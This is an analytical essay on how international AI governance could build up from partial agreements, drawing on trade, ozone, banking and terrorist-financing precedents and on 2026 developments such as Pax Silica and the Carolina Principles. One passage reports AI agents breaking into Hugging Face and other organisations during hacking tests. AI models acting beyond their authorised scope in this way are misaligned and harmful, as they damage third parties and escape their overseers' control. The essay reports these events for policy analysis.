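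Spillover wasn't automatic even in Europe. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the governments refused to give the High Authority emergency powers over production. Philippe Schmitter, a student of Haas, later described several ways governments respond to such crises. In "spill-back" they reduce both the range of subjects they handle together and the authority of their common institutions. After a short war with El Salvador in 1969, for example, Honduras put tariffs back on its neighbours' goods and in effect left the Central American Common Market. In "spill-around" governments take up more subjects without giving anyone more authority, which describes AI diplomacy since 2023 fairly well.

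Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps*, by a former South Korean delegate to UN cybersecurity talks, makes a modern case for functionalism. The UN began discussing cybersecurity in 1998 and took until 2015 to establish that international law applies to cyberspace. The talks later split into two rival groups. By contrast, a UN forum on vehicle rules took up car cybersecurity in 2018 and approved a regulation two years later. Japan and South Korea adopted it quickly, although neither belongs to the European regional commission that hosts the forum.

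The vehicle forum, however, had a large advantage. Its regulations rest on a 1958 treaty under which countries accept one another's vehicle approvals, and Japan and South Korea had joined it years earlier. The cybersecurity rule spread fast because manufacturers already needed those approvals to sell cars. An AI testing forum without such a treaty could write an equally good rule that few countries adopt.

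### Optional codes that later became compulsory

World trade law grew out of a temporary arrangement that lasted 47 years. In 1947, 23 countries concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which they expected to become part of a new International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved that organisation, so governments kept applying GATT provisionally, and had to follow much of it only as far as their existing laws allowed. The agreement lasted largely because a country that broke its tariff promises could expect others to withdraw theirs.

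In the Tokyo Round, which ended in 1979, negotiators added codes on subjects such as subsidies, product standards and government purchasing. Each country could choose which codes to join. This let willing countries test new rules without waiting for the rest. But most developing countries stayed out, and members ended up with different obligations.

The WTO removed most of that choice in 1995. Members had to accept nearly all the agreements as a single package, including new versions of most of the codes, and one dispute system covered them all. The United States and the European Community made the package hard to refuse by planning to leave the old GATT. A country that stayed out of the WTO would therefore have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

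WTO members tried the all-or-nothing method again in the Doha Round, launched in 2001, but it has not worked because disagreement on a few subjects held up all the others. Groups of members have since gone back to negotiating separate agreements.

Governments could copy the Tokyo Round by writing optional AI codes on reporting incidents, protecting model weights and counting training compute. Merging the codes into a single package later would be harder than it was in trade, because no country has a guaranteed benefit in AI that it would lose by refusing. Access to advanced chips is the closest equivalent, but buyers depend on American licences that Washington can change at will. If the countries that supply chips promised reliable access to members of an AI agreement, they could withhold that promise from countries that stayed out.

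### A framework first and protocols later

Governments can also agree on a general treaty first and add detailed ones, called protocols, later. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, they promised to study the ozone layer and take "appropriate measures" to protect it, but did not agree to cut any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals found in refrigerators and aerosols, by the end of the century.

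The protocol also made it expensive to stay out and fairly easy to tighten the rules:

- Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-party could escape the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits.
- Parties can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which binds those who voted against. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify.
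- Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund helped them pay.

Every member of the UN eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but its trade restrictions did not cover goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. The parties considered banning these goods and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Customs officers would face the same difficulty with goods that a company had designed using AI from an uncertified country.

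Most framework treaties have developed much more slowly. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, compare how long protocols took to enter into force after their parent treaties:

| Framework treaty | Later agreement | Delay between entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | Montreal Protocol | About four months |
| UN climate convention | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| UN climate convention | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
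| Convention on Biological Diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |

The structure of the CFC industry explains Montreal's speed better than the decision to start with a framework. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. Advanced AI also comes from a few companies, but it has no harmless substitute, because governments want the same abilities that make the models dangerous, such as finding weaknesses in software. An AI framework would more likely develop as slowly as the climate treaties did, unless a serious accident changed what governments wanted.

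### Overlapping institutions and small clubs

Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that governments had built a regime complex for climate change, a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. They thought improving it was more realistic than waiting for a comprehensive treaty. In a regime complex, different groups can deal with different parts of a problem, but the institutions may contradict one another, and governments can choose the least demanding one.

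Scholefield and colleagues describe similar proposals for AI. In one, an expert body would informally identify common goals and help institutions share information. This would reduce duplication, but an informal body could not resolve conflicts between institutions.

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) offers the most encouraging evidence for this model, drawing on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, a group of Southeast Asian states. The bodies chose different methods but similar priorities, including data protection and accountability for algorithms. On transparency, for example, APEC relies on officials who keep the final decision, while ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov recommends that governments accept different rules if they protect people equally well, and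 argues that such convergence will outlast negotiated deals because it doesn't depend on good relations.

Accepting equivalent protections is a sensible basis for mutual recognition. The durability claim is less convincing, because a government can drop a shared priority as easily as it adopted one. Governments also give up little by cooperating on most of the common priorities Turbov lists. The list includes health and climate applications but no limit on how powerful a model a developer may train.

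A club, which gives its members a benefit that outsiders don't get, is more demanding because it admits new members only if they meet its conditions. In 1998 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that a small group of committed states that admits others later often achieves deeper cooperation than a group that includes everyone from the start. Reluctant states can't weaken the initial rules if they join after those rules are written. The EU's enlargement is the best example, since applicants generally have to adopt EU law before they join.

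Clubs can also drive away the countries they need. Villalobos and Maas point out that India stayed out of the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention partly because it had no role in negotiating it. In 2024 they also warned that AI governance might split into an American-led group concerned with model safety and a rival group of developing countries under Chinese leadership. Two groups now exist along roughly those lines, but the American-led one focuses mainly on supply chains.

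### Where the existing AI agreements fit

| Agreement or body | Closest model | What is binding | Connection to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Club, without fixed benefits or entry conditions | Nothing | Could coordinate members' export controls; no formal link to the other three |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Club open to developing countries, with its own institution | Its founding agreement, once in force for its members; no known duties on developers | Refers to the UN Charter |
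| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Part of a regime complex | Nothing for states or firms | Could inform all the others |
| US-China incident channel and "minimum guardrails" | Functional cooperation on one task | Nothing known | Could use shared testing methods, but no common text requires it |

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. According to VOA (2026), its stated aim was to depend less on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026, as the Swedish trade site Evertiq reported in *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United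 Kingdom.

The signatories agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and promised to work together against theft and smuggling. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), a copy of the State Department's announcement, lists five proposed working groups. One would cover the security and resilience of AI, and the others would cover supply chains, adoption and "pro-innovation policy frameworks". No group's stated task is to set safety requirements for models.

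Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, an Italian analysis, describes the declaration as a non-binding political understanding that provides no money. It adds that the European Commission had not yet signed and had expressed doubts about vague definitions and the EU's freedom to regulate. According to A News, the American official in charge expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week.

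Membership in Pax Silica does not yet guarantee much. The day after Singapore signed, the United States released its rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent there. Pax Silica could become a real club if it gave predictable access to chips to members that adopted specified safety laws. At present, a country can join without changing how it supervises AI developers.

In July 2026, twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that the agreement provides for an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there. A day later, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars.

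A founding agreement of this kind is normally a treaty, so the organisation may have a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica. But its reported aims are general, such as keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. Members could be legally bound to pay dues and attend meetings while their developers remained free to train any AI system. The organisation's first technical standards, if it writes any, will show whether it is drawing on ISO's work, which would connect it to other countries' rules, or creating a separate set, which would make the split worse.

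The scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 assesses evidence but can't tell governments what to do. The UN's global dialogue gives governments a place to discuss that evidence. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who found that shared scientific understanding had been a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. The panel could help in the same way if the United States and China both used its findings. Its most useful early product would probably be a common definition of a serious AI incident, since every other agreement needs one.

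In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents. It began as Treasury Secretary Bessent's proposal for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But in mid-November, VOA cited a Reuters report that the channel was not yet working and that communication still depended mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

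The "minimum guardrails" that BigGo Finance reported after the Shenzhen meeting are even vaguer. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Neither government has published a list of guardrails, and the reported understanding on military decisions is also unwritten.

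The incident channel is still the most promising of these pieces, because the two countries can use it without trusting each other's regulations. It also includes both governments, which most other AI agreements do not. It is only weakly connected to those agreements for now. If the two countries agreed on which incidents require an alert, other countries could copy the definition, and developers might eventually have to report the same incidents to their own governments.

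### The case for a comprehensive framework

Villalobos and Maas argue that a framework convention on AI may be the most workable way to avoid a patchwork of unrelated treaties. It would bring safety, benefit sharing and technical standards into one system, which would give developing countries a reason to join an agreement that mainly restricts developers in a few rich countries. A permanent conference would also guarantee every party a place in later negotiations, making it harder for powerful states to choose new partners for each subject.

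They add that a framework suits a technology nobody fully understands. Early in a technology's life, regulators can still influence it but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is hard to change. A detailed treaty written too soon could lock in bad rules for decades, while a framework can leave the details to later protocols.

Villalobos and Maas acknowledge the drawbacks of a framework convention. Governments may do only what its vague minimum duties require, or ratify the framework and refuse the protocols. The convention might also reduce pressure to regulate AI by giving the impression that this is already happening. Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a hybrid with detailed duties on subjects where states already agree, general duties elsewhere, and a list of protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. Trade access and AI-related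 benefits would depend on compliance.

This design fixes several weaknesses of ordinary frameworks, but governments that are required to negotiate can still fail to agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which the proposal cites as an example of a hybrid, regulated shipments in detail and left liability to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but it had still not taken effect 25 years later.

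Villalobos and Maas's list of common ground also looks optimistic now. They relied partly on UN resolutions from 2024 and suggested that a convention could ban some highly advanced systems. The US government has since rejected global regulation of AI altogether. The detailed part of a hybrid would currently have to be much smaller, perhaps limited to reporting incidents and helping countries respond to them.

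Scholefield and colleagues want a stricter instrument, a conditional AI safety treaty, under which development above a compute threshold could continue only if auditors were convinced that the risk was acceptable. The national AI institutes would set the threshold and examine models during training, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models and would make no exception for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues say it would need both the United States and China.

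A treaty like this would deal with the problem more directly than any of the existing measures, but it also depends most on agreement that governments have not yet reached. Scholefield and colleagues recognise this, and even in their case for a treaty they recommend that governments start with partial measures such as incident reporting, customer checks by cloud companies, and audits of security and governance. They expect these measures to build the evidence and political support for a treaty.

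### Whether separate agreements can close the gaps

Villalobos and Maas compare a framework with a "piecemeal approach", meaning isolated treaties with no way to add further agreements. Their criticism of that approach is fair, but it applies less to partial agreements that are connected to each other. The Tokyo codes could be merged because they shared an institution and most of their members. A narrow treaty can also avoid becoming outdated if its parties can update it without ratifying a new one, as the ozone and shipping rules show.

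Some gaps can clearly be closed without a comprehensive treaty. Countries gain something from sharing a method for counting compute, recognising each other's tests or coordinating customer checks by data centres, even if most of the world doesn't take part.

Restraint between rivals, however, requires a reciprocal commitment. If either the United States or China limits its most powerful models and the other doesn't, the limit may put its own developers at a disadvantage. No number of domestic laws, working groups or technical standards will add up to that commitment. Villalobos and Maas are right about this gap, but a treaty between the two countries could fill it without a framework for everyone.

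A global framework would have to satisfy more governments than the Council of Europe's convention, including the United States and China, which have the most to lose. It would probably have similar exceptions for defence and unreleased models. The choice between a framework and separate agreements therefore matters less than whether those two governments will accept any shared limit.

### A practical order

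The precedents suggest starting with agreements that are useful on their own and that later ones can build on:

1. **Agree on definitions and measurements.** Governments need a common description of a serious incident and a common way to count compute before they can compare rules or reports.
2. **Put the US-China incident channel in writing.** After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states concluded a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. A convention on nuclear safety, with peer review, followed eight years after the accident. AI negotiators could have a notification text ready so that they don't have to draft one during a crisis.
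3. **Build a club with strict conditions.** Members should publish what they require and offer something valuable in return, such as reliable access to chips. Any country that meets the conditions should be able to join.
4. **Restrict trade with outsiders only after that.** The Montreal Protocol gave non-parties a way to escape its restrictions by complying, which made them easier to defend. Penalties before the entry terms are settled would look like a trade war and encourage a rival club.
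5. **Merge the agreements when leaving becomes expensive.** The WTO's founders could insist on a single package because countries already depended on access to their markets.

The first two steps could start together, since the incident channel needs only a rough definition. Work on a reciprocal limit between the United States and China should not wait for the others. If it comes last, the easier agreements could become an excuse for avoiding it, and by then both countries' armed forces might depend on the models in question.

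Outsiders can check whether the partial agreements are starting to connect by reading what each new text refers to. If a Pax Silica working group adopted an ISO method, or a Chinese-led standard used the UN panel's definition of an incident, the agreements would be easier to merge later. If each group writes its own definitions and admits members without asking them to change any law, governments will have more agreements to reconcile without gaining any authority to reconcile them.

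## When accumulation succeeds, stalls or reverses

Partial agreements can build on one another only if the parties keep to them, and some agreements are much easier to keep than others. A country that adopts its neighbours' plug shape gains nothing by cheating, but one that promises to limit its most powerful AI models might gain a lead over its rivals by breaking the promise.

### Coordination and the temptation to cheat

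Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between round and flat pins for their electrical plugs. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's. The numbers are invented.

| | B chooses round | B chooses flat |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses round** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses flat** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If country B chooses round pins, country A does best with round pins too, and neither then gains by switching. They therefore don't need inspectors or penalties to enforce the agreement.

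Each country usually has a favourite standard. If A's factories already make round pins, a shared round plug might be worth 4 to A and 2 to B, and a shared flat plug 2 to A and 4 to B. Both countries prefer any common plug to none, but they will bargain hard over which one. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a design for a universal plug in 1986, and only Brazil and South Africa have adopted versions of it, because switching would mean replacing sockets in every building. Governments that want a common format for AI test results therefore have a reason to agree early, before each country's laboratories have built their tools around different formats.

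A limit on AI training creates different incentives:

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks the limit** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Countries A and B both do better if both keep the limit than if both break it. But if B keeps it, A gets 4 by breaking it and only 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and nothing by keeping it. Each country therefore does better by breaking the limit, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone doesn't solve it.

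A penalty can remove the incentive to cheat on a partner who complies. If an outside body takes 2 points from any country that breaks the limit, cheating on that partner brings 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for complying.

The two countries can also enforce the limit themselves if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose each values next year's gains at 60% of this year's, and abandons the limit for good once it catches the other cheating. Keeping the limit indefinitely is then worth 7.5 to each country. Cheating is worth 5.5 if the other country finds out after one year, 7.3 after two and 8.4 after three. The limit would therefore survive if inspectors took two years to detect a breach, but not if they took three. The threat of retaliation also does little to deter a government that expects the first country with a sufficiently powerful system to dominate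 the rest.

The incentives change again if breaking the limit endangers everyone. Suppose that whenever either country breaks the limit, an accident lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. Cheating on a partner who complies now yields 2, less than the 3 each gets when both comply, so neither wants to cheat first. But a country that complies while the other cheats gets minus 2, compared with minus 1 if it cheats too. Two governments both convinced of the danger would find a limit much easier to keep, though each would still want proof that the other was keeping it.

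Most AI rules can be sorted by these incentives:

| Rule | Main incentive | What could hold it together |
|---|---|---|
| Common format for test results | Everyone gains from one format, but each prefers its own | Little, once most laboratories use it |
| Common method for counting training compute | Same | Little, apart from access to records |
| Common definition of a serious incident | Same | Little |
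| Reporting one's own incidents | Others gain from the warning, while the reporter risks embarrassment and lawsuits | Fines for silence, or protection for those who report |
| Running an expensive safety test | A developer saves money and time by skipping it | Buyers or regulators who insist on it |
| Refusing to sell chips to a rival country | Each supplier gains by selling while the others refuse | Matching laws in all the supplier countries |
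| Limit on training | Each side may gain a lead by breaking it | Verification, penalties or a shared fear of accidents |

Incident reports appear twice because agreeing on a reporting form is a coordination problem, but filling it in honestly is not. The United States and China have made more progress on the easier rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they have agreed in principle to explore sharing information about serious AI incidents, while chip controls remain in dispute.

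### When powerful states agree and when they don't

Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that international lawyers rely too heavily on the prisoner's dilemma, which offers only one way to cooperate. Governments have to choose among many possible agreements that distribute the burdens and benefits differently. Shaffer and Pollack cite the political scientist James Fearon, who modelled cooperation in two stages, with governments first bargaining over the terms and then enforcing them. A long-lasting agreement is easier to enforce because a government that cheats has more to lose later. But it is harder to negotiate, since each side knows it will have to live with bad terms for years. Soft law is easier to negotiate but harder to enforce, which may be why governments have signed many AI declarations but accepted few obligations.

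Shaffer and Pollack use the bargaining problem to explain when soft and hard law support each other. If powerful states agree on a policy, soft law tends to come first and hard law builds on it. Their examples include the ozone agreements and the 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials, where the United States pushed for rules and European countries came to agree. If powerful states disagree, each takes the subject to whichever institution favours its position, and the resulting texts undermine one another.

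Trade in films shows how this can happen. During the trade talks that created the WTO, the United States wanted open markets for films and television, and the EU wanted an exception for culture. Neither got everything it wanted. European governments then turned to other institutions:

1. In 2000 they adopted a non-binding declaration on cultural diversity through the Council of Europe.
2. In 2001 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a similar declaration for the whole world.
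3. In 2005 UNESCO adopted a binding convention that affirms each country's right to protect its own culture. Only the United States and Israel opposed it.

The convention imposes few real duties and has no binding way to settle disputes. Its main use is to give governments a text they can cite when someone challenges their film quotas or subsidies at the WTO. In this case soft law became formally binding, and its supporters wanted it to weaken another binding rule. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) found similar tactics in international security. On humanitarian intervention, for example, governments used non-binding statements to undermine long-standing law on the use of force.

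The 2010 article presents these patterns as hypotheses and illustrates them with selected cases, but does not test them. There is also some risk of circularity, because observers may take the hardening of rules as evidence that powerful states agreed. Shaffer and Pollack do usefully warn about selection bias. They suspect that earlier research made soft law look like a natural step towards hard law because it mostly studied subjects where the United States and the EU agreed. The same bias could affect predictions about AI that are based on banking, aviation and the ozone layer.

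The powerful states on AI include China as well as the United States and the EU. All three can probably accept shared measurement methods, so a voluntary ISO standard on counting compute has a fair chance of entering domestic law. They disagree about mandatory safety rules and chip exports, so a new declaration on those subjects is as likely to be an attempt to promote one side's position as a step towards a binding rule.

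### What crises change

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argued that binding agreements on AI will follow crises instead of preventing them. His main reasons were that no leading AI power has much to gain from an agreement the others would accept, and that governments' views of AI change so quickly that a compromise will be out of date before anyone signs it. He cited the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent. The race to build warships had continued for years after the First World War, and ended only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had less need of a bigger navy.

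Earlier crises did speed up rule-making, but the texts they produced were often voluntary.

German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, on the afternoon of 26 June 1974. Other banks had already paid it in German marks that day and never received the dollars they were owed in New York, where it was still morning. Within six months the central banks of the leading economies had set up the Basel Committee, and in 1975 its members reached a legally non-binding agreement on which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches. The Committee's capital ratio came only in 1988, after a debt crisis in Latin America had given regulators another reason to act. The specific flaw that Herstatt exposed lasted until at least 2002, when banks started a system that makes the two halves of a currency trade settle together. Using that system is still optional.

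A UN convention against terrorist financing had existed since 1999, but only four states had ratified it by the time of the September 2001 attacks, and it took effect in April 2002. Almost immediately after the attacks, Security Council Resolution 1373 made one part of the rules a legal duty for every state. FATF added eight recommendations in October 2001 that were more detailed, but those stayed voluntary.

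In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

These incidents changed companies' behaviour for a while. OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The White House Accord and the plan for an incident channel between the United States and China followed in September. But the companies decided for themselves when to stop and resume, and neither the Accord nor the channel creates a legal duty. The binding rules in force that summer, such as the EU's requirement to report serious incidents,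 all predated the break-ins. California's law may not have covered the break-ins, because under it loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury.

So far, 2026 resembles 1974 more than 2001. Governments created new channels and committees but left rules on conduct voluntary. One likely reason is that the break-ins killed nobody. Preparation also matters. After September 2001, governments could use a finished convention and an existing task force, but no comparable text on AI was ready in July 2026. Leicht recommends preparing narrow proposals that tired leaders could adopt at an emergency summit, and separately making sure that governments outside the United States and China understand AI well enough to take part.

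His argument is more persuasive about agreements between countries than about domestic law, because the EU and three American states passed binding AI laws without waiting for a catastrophe. Even after a crisis, agreement can be slow and incomplete. Governments took more than five years after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left its most disputed part, on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits from them, to a later annex. Leicht himself warns that hurried agreements can be bad, and gives the Treaty of Versailles as an example.

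### How Anthropic withdrew a pledge

Voluntary commitments can also weaken. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with what its models could do. It dropped that unconditional promise in a revised policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

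The prisoner's dilemma predicts this change. A company that stops alone falls behind, and the danger remains if a less careful rival carries on. Anthropic could reasonably argue that an unconditional promise to stop helps nobody in that case. Still, the new condition does little to solve the problem. It gives rivals no reason to stop, whereas a reciprocal promise ("we will stop if you do") would. And because it applies only if Anthropic is well ahead, it may never take effect in a close race.

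No one could prevent the change. Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, but they have no enforcement mechanism. California's SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months, but it lets a large developer change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore binds a company to its current promises but lets it weaken them. A legislature could close this gap by setting minimum content for the frameworks or by requiring a regulator's approval before a company removes a safeguard.

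### The Carolina Principles

Soft law can also accumulate in favour of lighter regulation. On 2 September 2026, technology ministers from the G20 group of large economies, meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on guidelines (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). The American commerce secretary said every member backed them, including China, Russia and the EU.

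Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported the day before that Washington would press other countries not to create new AI oversight bodies. Business Standard afterwards described the guidelines as calling on countries to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI. But the text, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), contains no such advice. The ministers agreed instead to:

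- apply existing rules for each industry to new technologies, where appropriate;
- limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address;
- consider the cost of delaying a technology when they decide how to regulate it;
- promote standards based on performance and outcomes, including international ones;
- update rules that no longer suit the technology.

Under this text, a government could still defend creating a new AI regulator by arguing that no existing agency can inspect a frontier model. The last item could also justify stricter rules if models became more dangerous. The United States won a general preference for light regulation, but apparently not the specific commitment it had wanted. The ministers' longer statement, G20 (2026), goes further in tone, affirming that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumer choice does little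 to protect people harmed by a model that someone else chose to use.

The Principles are as weak as most declarations that favour safety. They are non-binding, set no deadline, name no responsible body and require no reports. Each item is framed as something the ministers "aim to" do, and the preamble lets members apply the text flexibly. This helps explain why the EU could endorse the Principles while keeping the AI Act. The agreement came only a week after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, which is further evidence that a crisis does not automatically produce stricter rules. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Bloomberg after the meeting that attacks by rogue models would require governments to coordinate closely.

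G20 leaders had not adopted the Principles by 4 December 2026. They are due to meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December (enikos.gr, *G20*), and Business Standard reports that they will consider formal adoption there. The outcome is uncertain because members disagree about parts of the draft declaration, according to РИА Новости's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026). The known dispute is over an American attempt to rewrite the rule of equal treatment between trading partners, described by Осколкова (2026) in *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20*, which dates the last round of talks to 11 and 12 December. The Principles could therefore be left out of the final text for reasons unrelated to AI. They do fit the summit's agenda, which NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes as centred on deregulation, energy security and technological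 innovation.

Pressure from Washington might make the Principles binding, although adoption by the leaders would not. Business Standard reports that the administration has already used tariffs and other measures to push the EU to relax its digital rules. If American negotiators began to cite the Principles when they threatened tariffs, governments would face a penalty for departing from a voluntary text, and a norm against regulation would have hardened. Other governments could respond by quoting the clauses on regulatory gaps and international standards. Both sides would then be using the same soft law against each other, much as Shaffer and Pollack describe.

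### How long rules take

Even the successful precedents took years to progress from a first text to general compliance:

| Rule | First text | General compliance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel capital ratio | July 1988 | Most members' own rules, by the end of 1992 | 4½ years |
| Safety management on ships | November 1993, as a voluntary code | July 2002, when it became compulsory for the last main group of ships | Nearly 9 years |
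| Ending CFC production in industrialised countries | March 1985, without any cuts | January 1996 | Nearly 11 years |
| Rules against terrorist financing | October 2001 | More than 100 countries with strong laws, by 2015 | About 14 years |
| Optional trade codes | 1979 | 1995, when most became part of the WTO package | About 16 years |

AI has developed much faster. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double about thirteen times in the 4½ years that the Basel ratio took, an increase of more than 8,000 times. That is too far to extrapolate reliably, but even at half the speed, the increase would be around 90 times. This best-known measure of progress is also nearing its limit, because METR considers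 its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

Another measure comes from ARC Prize, which tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The best score rose from about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The first standard for the EU AI Act took nearly nine months to go from the end of its public enquiry to citation in the Official Journal.

A model that is good at puzzles or software tasks isn't necessarily dangerous, and a duty to report accidents still applies when models improve. The greatest worry is that rules containing a number or a specific test, such as compute thresholds, will go out of date.

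A single government can act much faster. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect three days after its release. In June 2026 the United States blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Business Standard, but it soon lifted the block. It also abandoned the Diffusion Rule before most of the rule's requirements took effect. The AI rules adopted fastest have been the easiest to reverse, because the government that wrote them didn't need anyone else's consent.

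### The conditions compared

The precedents suggest six conditions that help rules to accumulate: (1) a few suppliers or markets control something that others need; (2) outsiders can measure whether someone complies; (3) a powerful government sponsors the rule; (4) someone other than the rule-maker has a reason to punish violators; (5) the parties can update the rule without starting again; and (6) parties lose a lot by leaving.

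Two failures help to show which conditions matter most, since a list drawn only from successes proves little. The shipping charge that governments postponed in 2025 covered measurable emissions. The International Maritime Organization already had a working procedure for new rules, and ports could turn ships away. The Diffusion Rule had a clear unit of measurement and relied on a few suppliers, who would have had to refuse sales. Both failed when the US government opposed them. Two cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that the other conditions can't make up for a great power's opposition.

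AI standards mainly lack someone to enforce them, while compute rules have more force but depend heavily on one government.

| Condition | Basel ratio | FATF | Montreal Protocol | AI standards | Compute rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated supply | Yes, banking in London and New York | Yes, international payments | Yes, a few CFC makers | Partly, few frontier developers but no need for a certificate | Yes for chips, but China is building its own |
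| Measurable conduct | Yes | Partly, laws more than enforcement | Yes | Partly, procedures more than safety | Mostly, if regulators can see the records |
| Strong sponsor | Yes, the United States and Britain | Yes, the G7 | Yes, the United States | Partly, the EU, which has postponed its main duties | Partly, the United States for chips; the EU, South Korea and three American states for thresholds |
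| Third party that punishes | Yes, lenders and foreign regulators | Yes, banks, though the size of the effect is disputed | Yes, countries that blocked imports | Few so far, mainly some buyers | Chip suppliers, under government orders; none for thresholds |
| Update procedure | Yes, but slow | Yes | Yes, by a two-thirds vote for chemicals already listed | Yes, but usually about three years | Fast for US export rules and possible in the EU; slow in American states |
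| Cost of exit | High for most banks, low for the largest economies | High for small states, low for large ones | High | Low | High for foreign chip buyers, low for the governments that write the rules |
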